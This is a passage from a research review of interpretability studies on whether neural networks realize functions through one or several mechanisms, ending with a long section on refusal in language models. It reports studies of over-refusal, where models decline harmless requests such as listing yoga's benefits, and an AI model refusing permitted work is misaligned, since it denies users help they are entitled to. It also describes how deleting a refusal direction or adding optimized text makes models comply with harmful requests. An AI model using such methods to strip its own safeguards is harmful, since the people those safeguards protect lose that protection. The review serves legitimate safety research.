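An overlapping team then challenged the difference at the lower level as well. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analyzed whole groups of neurons that share a frequency in 703 trained networks. In the supposed clock networks, these groups arranged the inputs in a flat disc, as in the pizza networks. The same was true of a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. That network's neurons also responded most strongly when the two inputs were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a mark of the pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock is possible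 in theory but does not arise naturally.

This is a success for the reductionists, because two mechanisms that had become a standard example of diversity turned out to be much more alike when researchers compared groups of neurons. But the similarity depends partly on how broadly one defines a family of mechanisms. Networks that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, learned a doughnut-shaped arrangement in four dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues put it in the same family as the disc because flattening the doughnut produces the disc.

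Control depends on how the networks respond to edits, and here the two types did differ. Cutting the embeddings down to three circles lowered the pizza network's accuracy by almost 9 percentage points but did not affect the clock network's. With only one circle left, the pizza network failed completely at certain distances between the inputs, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance. Like the overheated crabs, the networks behaved alike until someone disturbed them, and this is true even if both are classified as pizzas.

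Even when two networks use the same algorithm, the same edit may not work on both. One pizza network that Zhong and colleagues studied relied on frequencies 3, 17 and 44. Deleting frequency 17 would damage that network but do nothing to another that had never learned it. Researchers can still apply what they learned from one network by looking for frequencies in the next.

### Several mechanisms or several explanations?

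The dispute over clocks and pizzas also shows that multiple realization can be hard to distinguish from non-identifiability, in which the evidence fits several explanations of one network equally well. If two explanations fit a model's only refusal mechanism, researchers may mistake them for descriptions of two different mechanisms.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in networks so small that they could check the possible explanations one by one. Their main example was a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. Many combinations of simpler logical operations produce XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

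They first tested every circuit in the network by deleting everything outside it and checking whether the circuit still computed XOR. For 85 circuits, it did so perfectly. They then looked for every consistent way to label the neurons in each of these circuits as logical operations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also worked in reverse, starting with an algorithm and searching the network for places where its variables might be. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 locations that passed the standard causal test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

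As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that started from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Many of the network's 45,543 explanations describe the same mechanism. The 535.8 labelings of a typical circuit are rival descriptions of the same neurons, and removing a neuron has the same effect whichever description is right. The 85 circuits come closer to multiple realization, because each can compute XOR without the rest of the network. However, two circuits count separately even if they differ by a single connection, so they may overlap so much that removing one shared neuron would disable them all. An engineer would want to know the smallest set of removals that stops every circuit from working, which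 cannot be determined from the number of circuits alone.

Rival explanations are a bigger problem when someone uses them to predict what happens on new inputs. Méloux and colleagues could test every input because XOR has only four, apart from the small amount of noise they added. But two explanations of refusal might give the same predictions for every prompt researchers have tried and different predictions for a new one.

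### Dormant pathways

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described how activation patching can make a network appear to use a mechanism that it normally doesn't. Patching along a direction may switch on a dormant pathway, a route through the network that can affect the output but is inactive on ordinary inputs.

Suppose, for example, that a tiny network turns an input x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output always equals x, and it comes entirely from the third value. The first value also equals x but has no effect on the output, while the second would affect the output if it were not always 0.

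A researcher patches along the direction halfway between the first value and the second, r = (0.707, 0.707, 0), copying from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The two runs differ along r by 2.83, so the patch adds 2.83 × r = (2, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5. The patch appears to succeed completely, although r does not involve the one value the network actually uses.

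Ablating r is just as misleading here. It turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output becomes 2 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0. The output is 0 for every x. So r passes both the sufficiency and necessity tests, but the ablation leaves the working mechanism intact and produces an opposite signal that cancels it. If further training or an unusual input changed the first value without changing the third, the cancellation would fail and the behavior would return.

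According to Méloux and colleagues, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that researchers can still use an explanation found this way to predict and manipulate the model, which is what a pragmatist wants. This reply is fair if the manipulation keeps working. But a dormant pathway is at first only a possible realizer, and researchers who count it as an actual one will overestimate how many mechanisms the model uses. Ignoring it would also be a mistake, because an attacker might find a way to activate it.

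### Comparing mechanisms without naming them

If every network has thousands of acceptable explanations, it may be easier to tell whether two networks work the same way than to say how either works. Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a test for this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

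In practice, they make variants of each model by altering components outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the mechanism unchanged. They then check whether one model's activations are closer to those of its own variants or to the other model's. The score is near 1 if neither is consistently closer, and 0 if each model is always closer to its own variants.

They first tried the test on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 transformers for each. Pairs of transformers with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The method therefore also measures degrees of similarity, which is useful when there is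 no agreement on how finely to distinguish algorithms.

Sun and Toneva then compared real language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that models in the GPT-2 family solve this with one circuit and models in the Pythia family with another. With their new test, Sun and Toneva found the same split, with average similarity scores of 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. However, two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models. The Pythia models had up to 2.8 billion parameters, so what researchers learn from a small member of a family may apply to a much larger one.

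This is good evidence of actual multiple realization between model families, but it depends on earlier researchers having identified the circuits correctly. If a circuit leaves out a part that matters, the altered variants may no longer share the original mechanism.

### Do capable models converge?

The Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Minyoung Huh and colleagues in 2024, suggests that this kind of diversity will shrink. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from text and another from images. If so, the mechanisms of advanced models might become more alike, and researchers could apply what they learn about one model to others.

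Much of the argument since then has been about how to measure similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can score as more similar because they are wider and have more layers to compare. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions, measured how much similarity remained by chance, and counted only what exceeded it. Much of the convergence in the overall arrangement of the representations disappeared, and the correlation between similarity in that arrangement and a model's language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a looser measure of similarity, based on whether two models agree on which items are nearest neighbors.

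Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that even the agreement about neighbors is coarse. Huh and colleagues had used 1,024 pairs of images and captions. In a collection that small, a vision model and a language model may both match one car with another because there is nothing closer. In a larger one, the vision model may match the car with another in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between the models' ten nearest neighbors fell from 13.5 percent to 0.8 percent.

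The hypothesis has since received some support. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable language models agree more with vision models if the captions are informative enough. But the overlap between a language model and a vision model was only a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same type. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that no linear map can align existing vision and language representations and that greater scale will not change this.

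The grain problem also applies here. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks criteria for similarity from loose to strict and points out that the original hypothesis requires agreement by the strictest criterion, while the evidence for it comes from one of the loosest.

For someone who wants to edit a chatbot, whether language models have similar representations and use them in the same way matters more than whether they resemble vision models. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. They divided each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' similarity was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Networks with random weights were more similar to one another than trained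 networks were, which suggests that much of the early similarity comes from the architecture. Information about whether an answer would be correct was also partly shared between models, but removing it changed at most 5.5 percent of predictions. Two models can therefore contain the same information without either making much use of it.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, got a more encouraging result by comparing effects on the output. For each word, they calculated the direction in a model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word. The arrangement of these directions was similar in language models from different families, especially in later layers, where the similarity score reached 0.78. They then fitted a rotation between two models on one set of words and used it to transfer steering vectors for other words.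 The rotation kept 92 percent of the steering effect of the best linear map. In one test, they took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in a language model trained only on text, rotated it, and added it to a model that can process images. The second model had correctly identified the dog in a photo, but after this change it reported an elephant.

This need not contradict the finding that models diverge in later layers, because the two studies measured different things. Usama and Chang compared activations on particular reasoning problems, while Murphy and Brostow compared average effects on single words. Two models could have matching directions for "elephant" and still arrive at the word by different reasoning. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that matching structure is not enough to determine what a state represents, because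 that also depends on how later parts of the system use the state.

The rotated vectors show that a direction found in one model can be used to cause a behavior in another. Like other steering results, they are weaker evidence about preventing a behavior.

### From addition to refusal

Small networks are most useful for refuting general claims. Experiments on them have shown that training on the same task does not guarantee the same mechanism, and that a direction can pass the standard tests without being part of the network's mechanism. Small networks are also good for testing new methods, because researchers can know the right answer in advance. If a method fails to distinguish sorting from counting, researchers should not trust it to compare two forms of deception.

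These small networks are a poor guide to how often different mechanisms can produce the same safety-relevant disposition. Addition modulo 59 has 3,481 possible pairs of inputs, and a researcher can check every one. Nobody can list all the prompts that a model should refuse, and there is no formula for deception to compare with the model's scores. Méloux and colleagues also found that larger networks had more explanations, but that networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer, at least up to four tasks. Language models are enormous and learn a vast number of tasks, so it is hard to guess which effect would dominate.

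The small networks started from separate random weights, whereas many chatbots inherit most of their weights from a common base model and learn to refuse only in later training. These chatbots' refusal mechanisms may therefore be more alike than the addition mechanisms of two networks trained independently.

Most of these experiments also compare one network with another, so they are weak evidence about whether a single model has more than one way to do the same thing. To learn whether GPT-2 has a second way to find the right name in the sentence about John and Mary, researchers have to remove the first way and see whether the model still outputs "Mary".

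## Whether networks compensate for removed parts

Wang and colleagues had already run that experiment on GPT-2 in 2022. They traced the circuit that completes the sentence with "Mary" and found attention heads, called "name movers", that copy the right name to the output. When they ablated these heads, other heads in later layers, which they called "backup name movers", began copying the name instead.

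This looks like the case Horgan imagined, in which one system has two realizers of the same function at the same time. GPT-2's backup heads take over during the same pass through the network, without any change to the weights, whereas a brain needs time to move a function after an injury. If most functions have such backups, an engineer who ablates one mechanism for deception may activate another.

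### Direct and total effect

Researchers measure compensation by comparing a component's direct effect on the model's answer with its total effect. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and a higher score makes a word more likely. The components' outputs add up in the residual stream, so researchers can calculate how much each component adds to a given word's score, which is its direct effect. The total effect is how much the score changes when researchers remove the component and let the rest of the network respond.

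Suppose a head adds 10 units to the score of "Mary", but removing it lowers the score by only 3. Other parts of the network have made up the remaining 7, so the compensation is 70 percent. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write this as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE = −3 − (−10) = 7,

where Δlogit is the change in the score and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If later parts needed the head's output to work properly, the score could instead fall by more than 10, and the result would be negative.

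The percentage of compensation does not determine whether the behavior survives. If 70 percent compensation still leaves a loss of 3 units, the model's answer stays "Mary" if "Mary" was 5 units ahead of "John", but changes to "John" if "Mary" was only 2 ahead.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used 1,209 factual prompts that the model could complete correctly, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one layer at a time, replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and measured every layer's direct effect before and after each ablation.

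In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads in layer 18. The heads in layer 20 then contributed much more to the right answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Compensation restored about 70 percent of the lost score for ablations in the middle layers.

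Dropout can't be the general reason networks compensate for removed parts, because Chinchilla 7B does so and was trained without it. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which favors networks with backups. It may still contribute in GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues suspected it had produced the backup heads. McGrath and colleagues were puzzled that a network would use parameters to guard against damage that never happens in normal use. They conjectured that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would have a similar effect to dropout.

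In the argument about substrate-flexible risk, the Hydra effect serves as evidence that networks can produce the same behavior by different routes. However, only part of the 70 percent compensation came from other attention layers taking over. Some late multilayer perceptrons normally lower the score of the leading answer, and they lowered it by less when an ablation had already weakened that answer. After ablations in earlier layers, other attention layers did much of the compensating, but by layer 23 of 32 nearly all of it came from this weaker suppression.

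### Three ways to get 70 percent

Weaker suppression is not a second realizer, because nothing new produces the answer. The table shows three imaginary networks in which a head contributes 10 of the 30 points in a score, and removing it lowers the score to 27.

| Source of compensation | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| A backup head becomes active | 10 + 0 + 20 = 30 | 0 + 7 + 20 = 27 |
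| A suppressing layer suppresses less | 10 − 7 + 27 = 30 | 0 − 0 + 27 = 27 |
| Normalization amplifies what remains | 10 + 20 = 30 | 0 + 20 × 1.35 = 27 |

The direct effect is 10 and the total effect is 3 in all three networks, so these two measurements can't distinguish them. In the first network, an engineer can lower the score further, to 20, by also removing the backup head. In the second, the head and the suppressing layer together originally added only 3, and the ablation has already removed all of it.

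The third network depends on a step called normalization, in which a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a component usually shortens the stream, so the network divides by a smaller number and everything left counts for more. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, Rushing and Nanda show that, when nothing else in the network responds,

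Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

For the network in the table, this gives 0.35 × 30 − 1.35 × 10 = −3. A 35 percent change in scale is unrealistically large, but heads usually contribute much less than a third of the score, so a much smaller change is enough to offset much of a head's contribution. If a head adds 0.5 to a score of 15 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so a 2 percent change in scale has compensated for 58 percent of the head's contribution.

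Normalization cannot bring back a direction that an ablation has set to zero, because any multiple of zero is zero. It can only strengthen what other components were already contributing.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether compensation also occurs outside narrow tasks. They ablated individual attention heads in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and other models, using up to a million tokens of ordinary text. Most heads matter for only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda focused on the 2 percent where each head had its largest direct effect.

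Rushing and Nanda found that models of different sizes and families partially compensate for the removal of many heads in their later layers. The amount of compensation varied widely, even for the same head. A model might barely compensate on one word, but compensate so much on another that it did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda therefore reject simple rules such as "the network restores 70 percent of what every late head does". The 70 percent figure comes from Chinchilla 7B and is an average for that model's middle layers on one type of prompt.

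Normalization explained a substantial part of the compensation. In some Pythia models, nothing other than normalization could respond to the ablation of the last attention heads, yet the models still compensated. On average, across many layers, normalization made up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda warn that this figure is only a rough indication. Elsewhere they describe it as 30 percent of the compensation, which would usually be a smaller amount.

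The method of ablation also affects the result. For one head in a small Pythia model, Rushing and Nanda found that when they replaced the head's output with zeros, normalization amplified the rest of the stream on every token they examined. When they used the head's output from unrelated text instead, it did so on about 91 percent of tokens. They point out that an ablation can put a network in a state that no real input would produce, so some apparent self-repair may be a side effect of the experiment.

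Neurons that suppress the answer accounted for much of the rest. A few of them often produced most of a layer's compensation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron made up for 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. But different neurons did this on different prompts. In the small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the compensation on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined. Ablating these neurons along with the head to prevent the compensation would tend to raise the answer's score, because most of them still lower it a little.

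The backup name movers are a better candidate for a second realizer. Rushing and Nanda report that on more varied text, these heads sometimes copy names even without any ablation. They therefore seem to be ordinary name movers that are usually inactive on sentences like the one about John and Mary. When Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the main name movers normally receive, the heads started copying names.

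This suggests that both groups respond to the same earlier signal that there is a name to copy, and that the main name movers normally cancel the signal once they have copied it. If so, removing this shared signal might stop both groups from copying.

Rushing and Nanda connect this to the "iterative inference" hypothesis that each layer refines a guess at the final answer by reducing the remaining error, so a later layer can do a task that an earlier one failed to do. In support, they found heads that contribute less when researchers add the head's own output to its input, as if the task were already done. But they also noticed that networks do not seem to compensate for the heads in induction circuits, and they suggest that some tasks may be too basic, or too complicated, for several layers to share.

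### Corrections in newer models

Chinchilla, GPT-2, Pythia and the first Llama models all date from 2023 or earlier. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, 2026) found a related pattern in newer models without ablating anything. They used cosine similarity to compare what different layers add to the residual stream. This measure is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

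In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the vectors added by neighboring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. At that similarity, if both vectors have length 10, the later layer cancels 2 units of what the earlier one added. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. Training produces the opposition between neighboring layers, since it was absent from OLMo 7B after 5 percent of training and had begun to appear by 21 percent. Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of one layer's contribution and found that the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

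Ablating a layer in one of these models should therefore also remove some of the opposition to it, making the total effect smaller than the direct effect even if the model had no backup. Weaker suppression is thus a plausible source of compensation in newer models, but it is not evidence that they have backup heads. The pattern does not appear in GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads, or in Microsoft's Phi models.

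The number of corrections per token also grew by about one for every 1,000 tokens of context. Measurements on short factual prompts may therefore poorly predict how much a network compensates in a long conversation.

### Facts with several paths

In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that models recall facts through several paths, and that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so researchers can still interpret the paths.

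A network can still recall a fact after losing many neurons, even if none of them is a backup. Suppose twenty neurons each add 1 to the score of the right answer, and the best wrong answer scores 11.5. The right answer wins as long as any twelve of the neurons remain, so 125,970 overlapping sets of twelve could each count as a realizer. The network can lose up to eight of the neurons without anything compensating for them, but removing any nine loses the fact. Resistance to small edits may therefore mean only that the right answer scored well above the alternatives.

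One of Shone and Dunlap's examples shows a different difficulty. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" to the output both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has a single clear output, and Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer. But the model uses this neuron for two unrelated facts, so switching it off to weaken one would also weaken the other.

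### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Even if a fact has several paths, editing the model at the most important location seems sensible. This reasoning guided the choice of layer in ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one multilayer perceptron. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

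They located facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. The researchers then copied activations from a few layers of the original run into the noisy one. If this raised the probability to 0.462, the tracing effect would be

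(0.462 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5.

A large tracing effect in certain layers suggests that they carry the fact. Hase and colleagues scored an edit by how much it raised the probability of a new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase. An edit that raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.91 would score 0.81 / 0.9 = 0.9.

They then asked how much of the variation in ROME's success they could predict. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 percent and the tracing effect for 1.6 percent. Together, the two accounted for 94.8 percent, so tracing added almost nothing once they knew the layer. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and success was slightly negative (−0.13).

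These numbers partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and several other goals, including erasing a fact. Across all of these, the layer accounted for an average of 58.5 percent of the variation, leaving much more to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Its failure to help with erasure is especially surprising, since knowing where a fact is should matter most when trying to remove it.

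Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, a fact has more possible realizers than actual ones. An edit to a layer that does not store the fact could create a new realizer that overrides the old one. This would explain why an engineer can insert a false fact without finding where the true one is stored, since inducing a behavior takes only one sufficient mechanism. An edit that lowers the probability of the true answer might also override the original mechanism without removing it.

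Hase and colleagues caution that they studied only simple facts in short English prompts, in two fairly small models. Other ways of choosing a target might work better than causal tracing. A preliminary report in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) finds that a feature's connections to later parts of a model predict whether steering with it will change behavior. Unlike causal tracing, which identifies activations that can restore an answer, these connections show what the rest of the model can do with a feature.

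### From single words to dispositions

Most of these experiments measure the score of one correct word. A disposition such as refusal has no single correct word, because a model can decline in many ways, and a response may begin like a refusal but still help. Rushing and Nanda note that the mechanisms they describe may not explain compensation in behaviors that a component influences less directly. Deception probably involves many such indirect effects, since the output depends on earlier computations about what is true and what the user believes.

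Networks may also have fewer backup mechanisms for dispositions than for facts. The same fact can appear in thousands of pretraining documents, but a model usually learns to refuse later, from far fewer examples. However, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that later training reuses functions that neurons learned in pretraining. A disposition built from these functions could inherit whatever redundancy they have. Shone and Dunlap also found that they could steer behavior with individual neurons about as well as with trained methods, though inducing a behavior is easier than removing one.

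Compensation may also depend on where researchers intervene. In Chinchilla 7B, early layers had almost no direct effect on the model's output, but ablating one had a large total effect because later layers depended on it. If a model represents a request as harmful in its early layers, and several later mechanisms use that representation to produce a refusal, editing the shared representation makes it easier to prevent refusals but risks side effects.

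Researchers can also delete a direction after every layer, so that no later component can restore it. The network could then compensate only by using a different direction. If it still refused, that would be better evidence of a second mechanism than if it still refused after researchers removed a single head.

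## Whether refusal is one mechanism or several

Refusal is the fairest single test of whether a disposition has one realizer or several within a model, because researchers have studied it more closely than any other safety-relevant disposition. Several teams have also run the demanding version of the test, in which they delete a direction after every layer.

### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models from five families, with up to 72 billion parameters. They computed many candidate directions for each model and kept the one that best turned refusal on when they added it and off when they deleted it. Deleting that direction made the models answer harmful requests they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless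 ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The deletion changed little else. On tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic, the largest model in each family scored within 1.5 points of its usual result. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1 to 3.5 points, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

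Arditi and colleagues chose each direction because it did well on the sufficiency and necessity tests. Their result therefore shows that a direction passing both tests exists, as a reductionist would hope, but not whether there are others. They also left open what the direction represents, which could be refusal, harm or danger.

The deletion was also less effective on Llama 2 when the prompt contained the model's default safety instructions. With these instructions, the 70-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to 4.4 percent of harmful requests after the edit, compared with 62.9 percent without them. The Qwen models showed little difference. Since the edit covered every layer, Llama 2's remaining refusals probably depended on something outside the deleted direction. One model may therefore have different realizers of refusal in different contexts.

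### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for more refusal directions by optimization. They required that adding more of a direction should steadily raise the probability of refusal, and that deleting it should stop refusals of harmful requests without changing the answers to harmless ones. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, whole regions of activation space met these conditions. Each region was a cone, made up of all the directions

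r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0,

where the b's are perpendicular to one another. The λ's cannot be negative because moving backward along a b would weaken refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although the least effective directions in a cone got worse as they added dimensions. Larger Qwen models could support more dimensions than smaller ones.

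Five perpendicular directions need not be five mechanisms, because later layers can mix what earlier layers kept apart. When Wollschläger and colleagues deleted one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other also became weaker in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer l in the set,

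cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, λ) = cos(x̃⁽ˡ⁾ without μ, λ) and
cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, μ) = cos(x̃⁽ˡ⁾ without λ, μ).

Here x⁽ˡ⁾ is the normal activation and x̃⁽ˡ⁾ is the activation at the same layer when the model runs with the other direction deleted. In words, deleting either direction does not change how strongly the activations express the other.

Wollschläger and colleagues trained directions to come close to this condition and found several in each model that still affected refusal, though each new one was less effective than the last. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, deleting more of these directions at once stopped more refusals, and deleting four or more worked better than deleting the ordinary refusal direction. The researchers concluded that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

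But if each direction belonged to a separate mechanism that was enough for refusal, the model would still refuse after one was deleted, because the others would still work. Suppose a model refuses when a total signal reaches 10, and three independent directions each contribute 4 on a harmful request. Deleting any one direction lowers the total from 12 to 8, so the model complies. On a harmless request, where all three contribute 0, adding 10 along any one of them causes a refusal. Each direction therefore passes both the deletion test and the addition test, even though the three are parts of one realizer on the harmful request.

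If the threshold were 7, the model would still refuse after losing one direction but not after losing two. Real requests presumably differ in how far they exceed the threshold, so deleting one direction would stop some refusals and deleting several would stop more, as happened in Gemma. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) deleted a single direction in four models, and compliance with harmful requests rose sharply in all of them. They concluded that any redundancy these models have is "not functional".

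An optimizer can also find dormant pathways. To check for this, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for text that would weaken one of their independent directions when added to a prompt. They found some, and with it the model complied with 36 percent of harmful requests, about as many as when they deleted the direction. Prompts can therefore affect the direction, but the test relied on optimized text, which is unlike ordinary prompts. They also trained all their directions toward the same sample responses, generated with the ordinary refusal direction, so they may have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal.

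### Recognizing harm and refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues examined what the refusal direction represents. They compared a model's activations at the end of the user's instruction with those at the end of the whole prompt, which includes a few formatting markers after the instruction. When the model mistakenly accepted harmful requests, its activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt they resembled those for other accepted requests. This suggests that activations at the end of the instruction encode whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the prompt encode whether the model will refuse it.

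Adding either a harmfulness direction from the first position or a refusal direction from the second made models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two directions apart, Zhao and colleagues followed each harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

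They took this to mean that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgment of harm. That inference is weak, because "No" is a natural way to begin a refusal, so a direction that only promoted refusal words would produce that answer regardless of the model's judgment. The result for the harmfulness direction is stronger, since a direction that only triggered refusals would not make a model answer "Certainly".

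In some jailbreaks, the refusal signal was weak while the harmfulness signal remained strong. A classifier based on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 correctly classified 75 percent of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe content. *HARC* (2026) also found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, but found that jailbreaks suppress both. It introduces a training method that links the two directions.

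A model may have many representations of harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness directions can differ across categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. Similarly, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku learned features for specific kinds of harmful request in pretraining, and that later training combined them into a general "harmful requests" feature.

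### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. A request may be incomplete, may need an ability the model lacks, such as listening to a recording, or may treat the model as a person with a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* sorted these refusals, along with refusals of several kinds of harmful request, into 11 categories, including one for harmless requests refused by mistake. It then computed a direction for each category in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

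In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between the directions for two categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes were nearly parallel, at 0.92, while those for mistaken refusals and incomplete requests were almost perpendicular, at −0.06. Separate samples of prompts from the same category gave directions with an average similarity above 0.95, so chance variation in the choice of prompts does not explain the differences between categories.

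Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. In the main comparison, Gemma refused at least 92 percent of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93 percent of those it should answer, whichever direction the researchers added. Adding the directions at that strength hid differences between them. At less than a third of the strength, the direction for unqualified professional advice made Gemma refuse 82 percent of the prompts it should answer, while the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse 38 percent.

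The choice of direction also affected how the model worded its refusals. When the researchers added the direction from requests that treat the model as a person, Gemma cited its limits as an AI in every refusal, even though the requests were harmful. The direction from incomplete requests mostly produced refusals on the grounds that the request was unclear. In Llama 3, the link between direction and wording was weaker.

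Deleting a direction separated the categories more clearly. When the researchers deleted a direction derived from safety requests, the models almost never refused most kinds of harmful request, but they still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of the prompts in the non-safety categories. Exceptions included Llama 3, which still refused 43 percent of one set of safety requests and only 11 percent of incomplete requests. The researchers chose test prompts that Gemma normally refuses, so only Gemma's results compare a model with its own behavior before the deletion.

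The non-safety refusals are weak evidence that the safety-relevant disposition has several realizers. A disposition depends on its stimulus as well as its manifestation, and an incomplete question is a different stimulus from a request for help with a weapon. Two dispositions that both produce "I can't help with that" may therefore have different mechanisms without either being multiply realized.

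Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found a similar division in Llama 3.1 8B between justified refusals and mistaken ones, such as refusing to translate a sentence about chlorine gas. Justified refusals shared one direction across tasks. The directions for mistaken refusals differed between tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis, and their average had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the shared direction. Deleting the shared direction reduced justified refusals from 68 to 20 percent of harmful requests and had less effect on mistaken ones. A developer who deleted it to make a model less overcautious would therefore reduce justified refusals more than mistaken ones. Steering each task separately eliminated the mistaken refusals and did less damage.

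### Why a mixed direction reaches further

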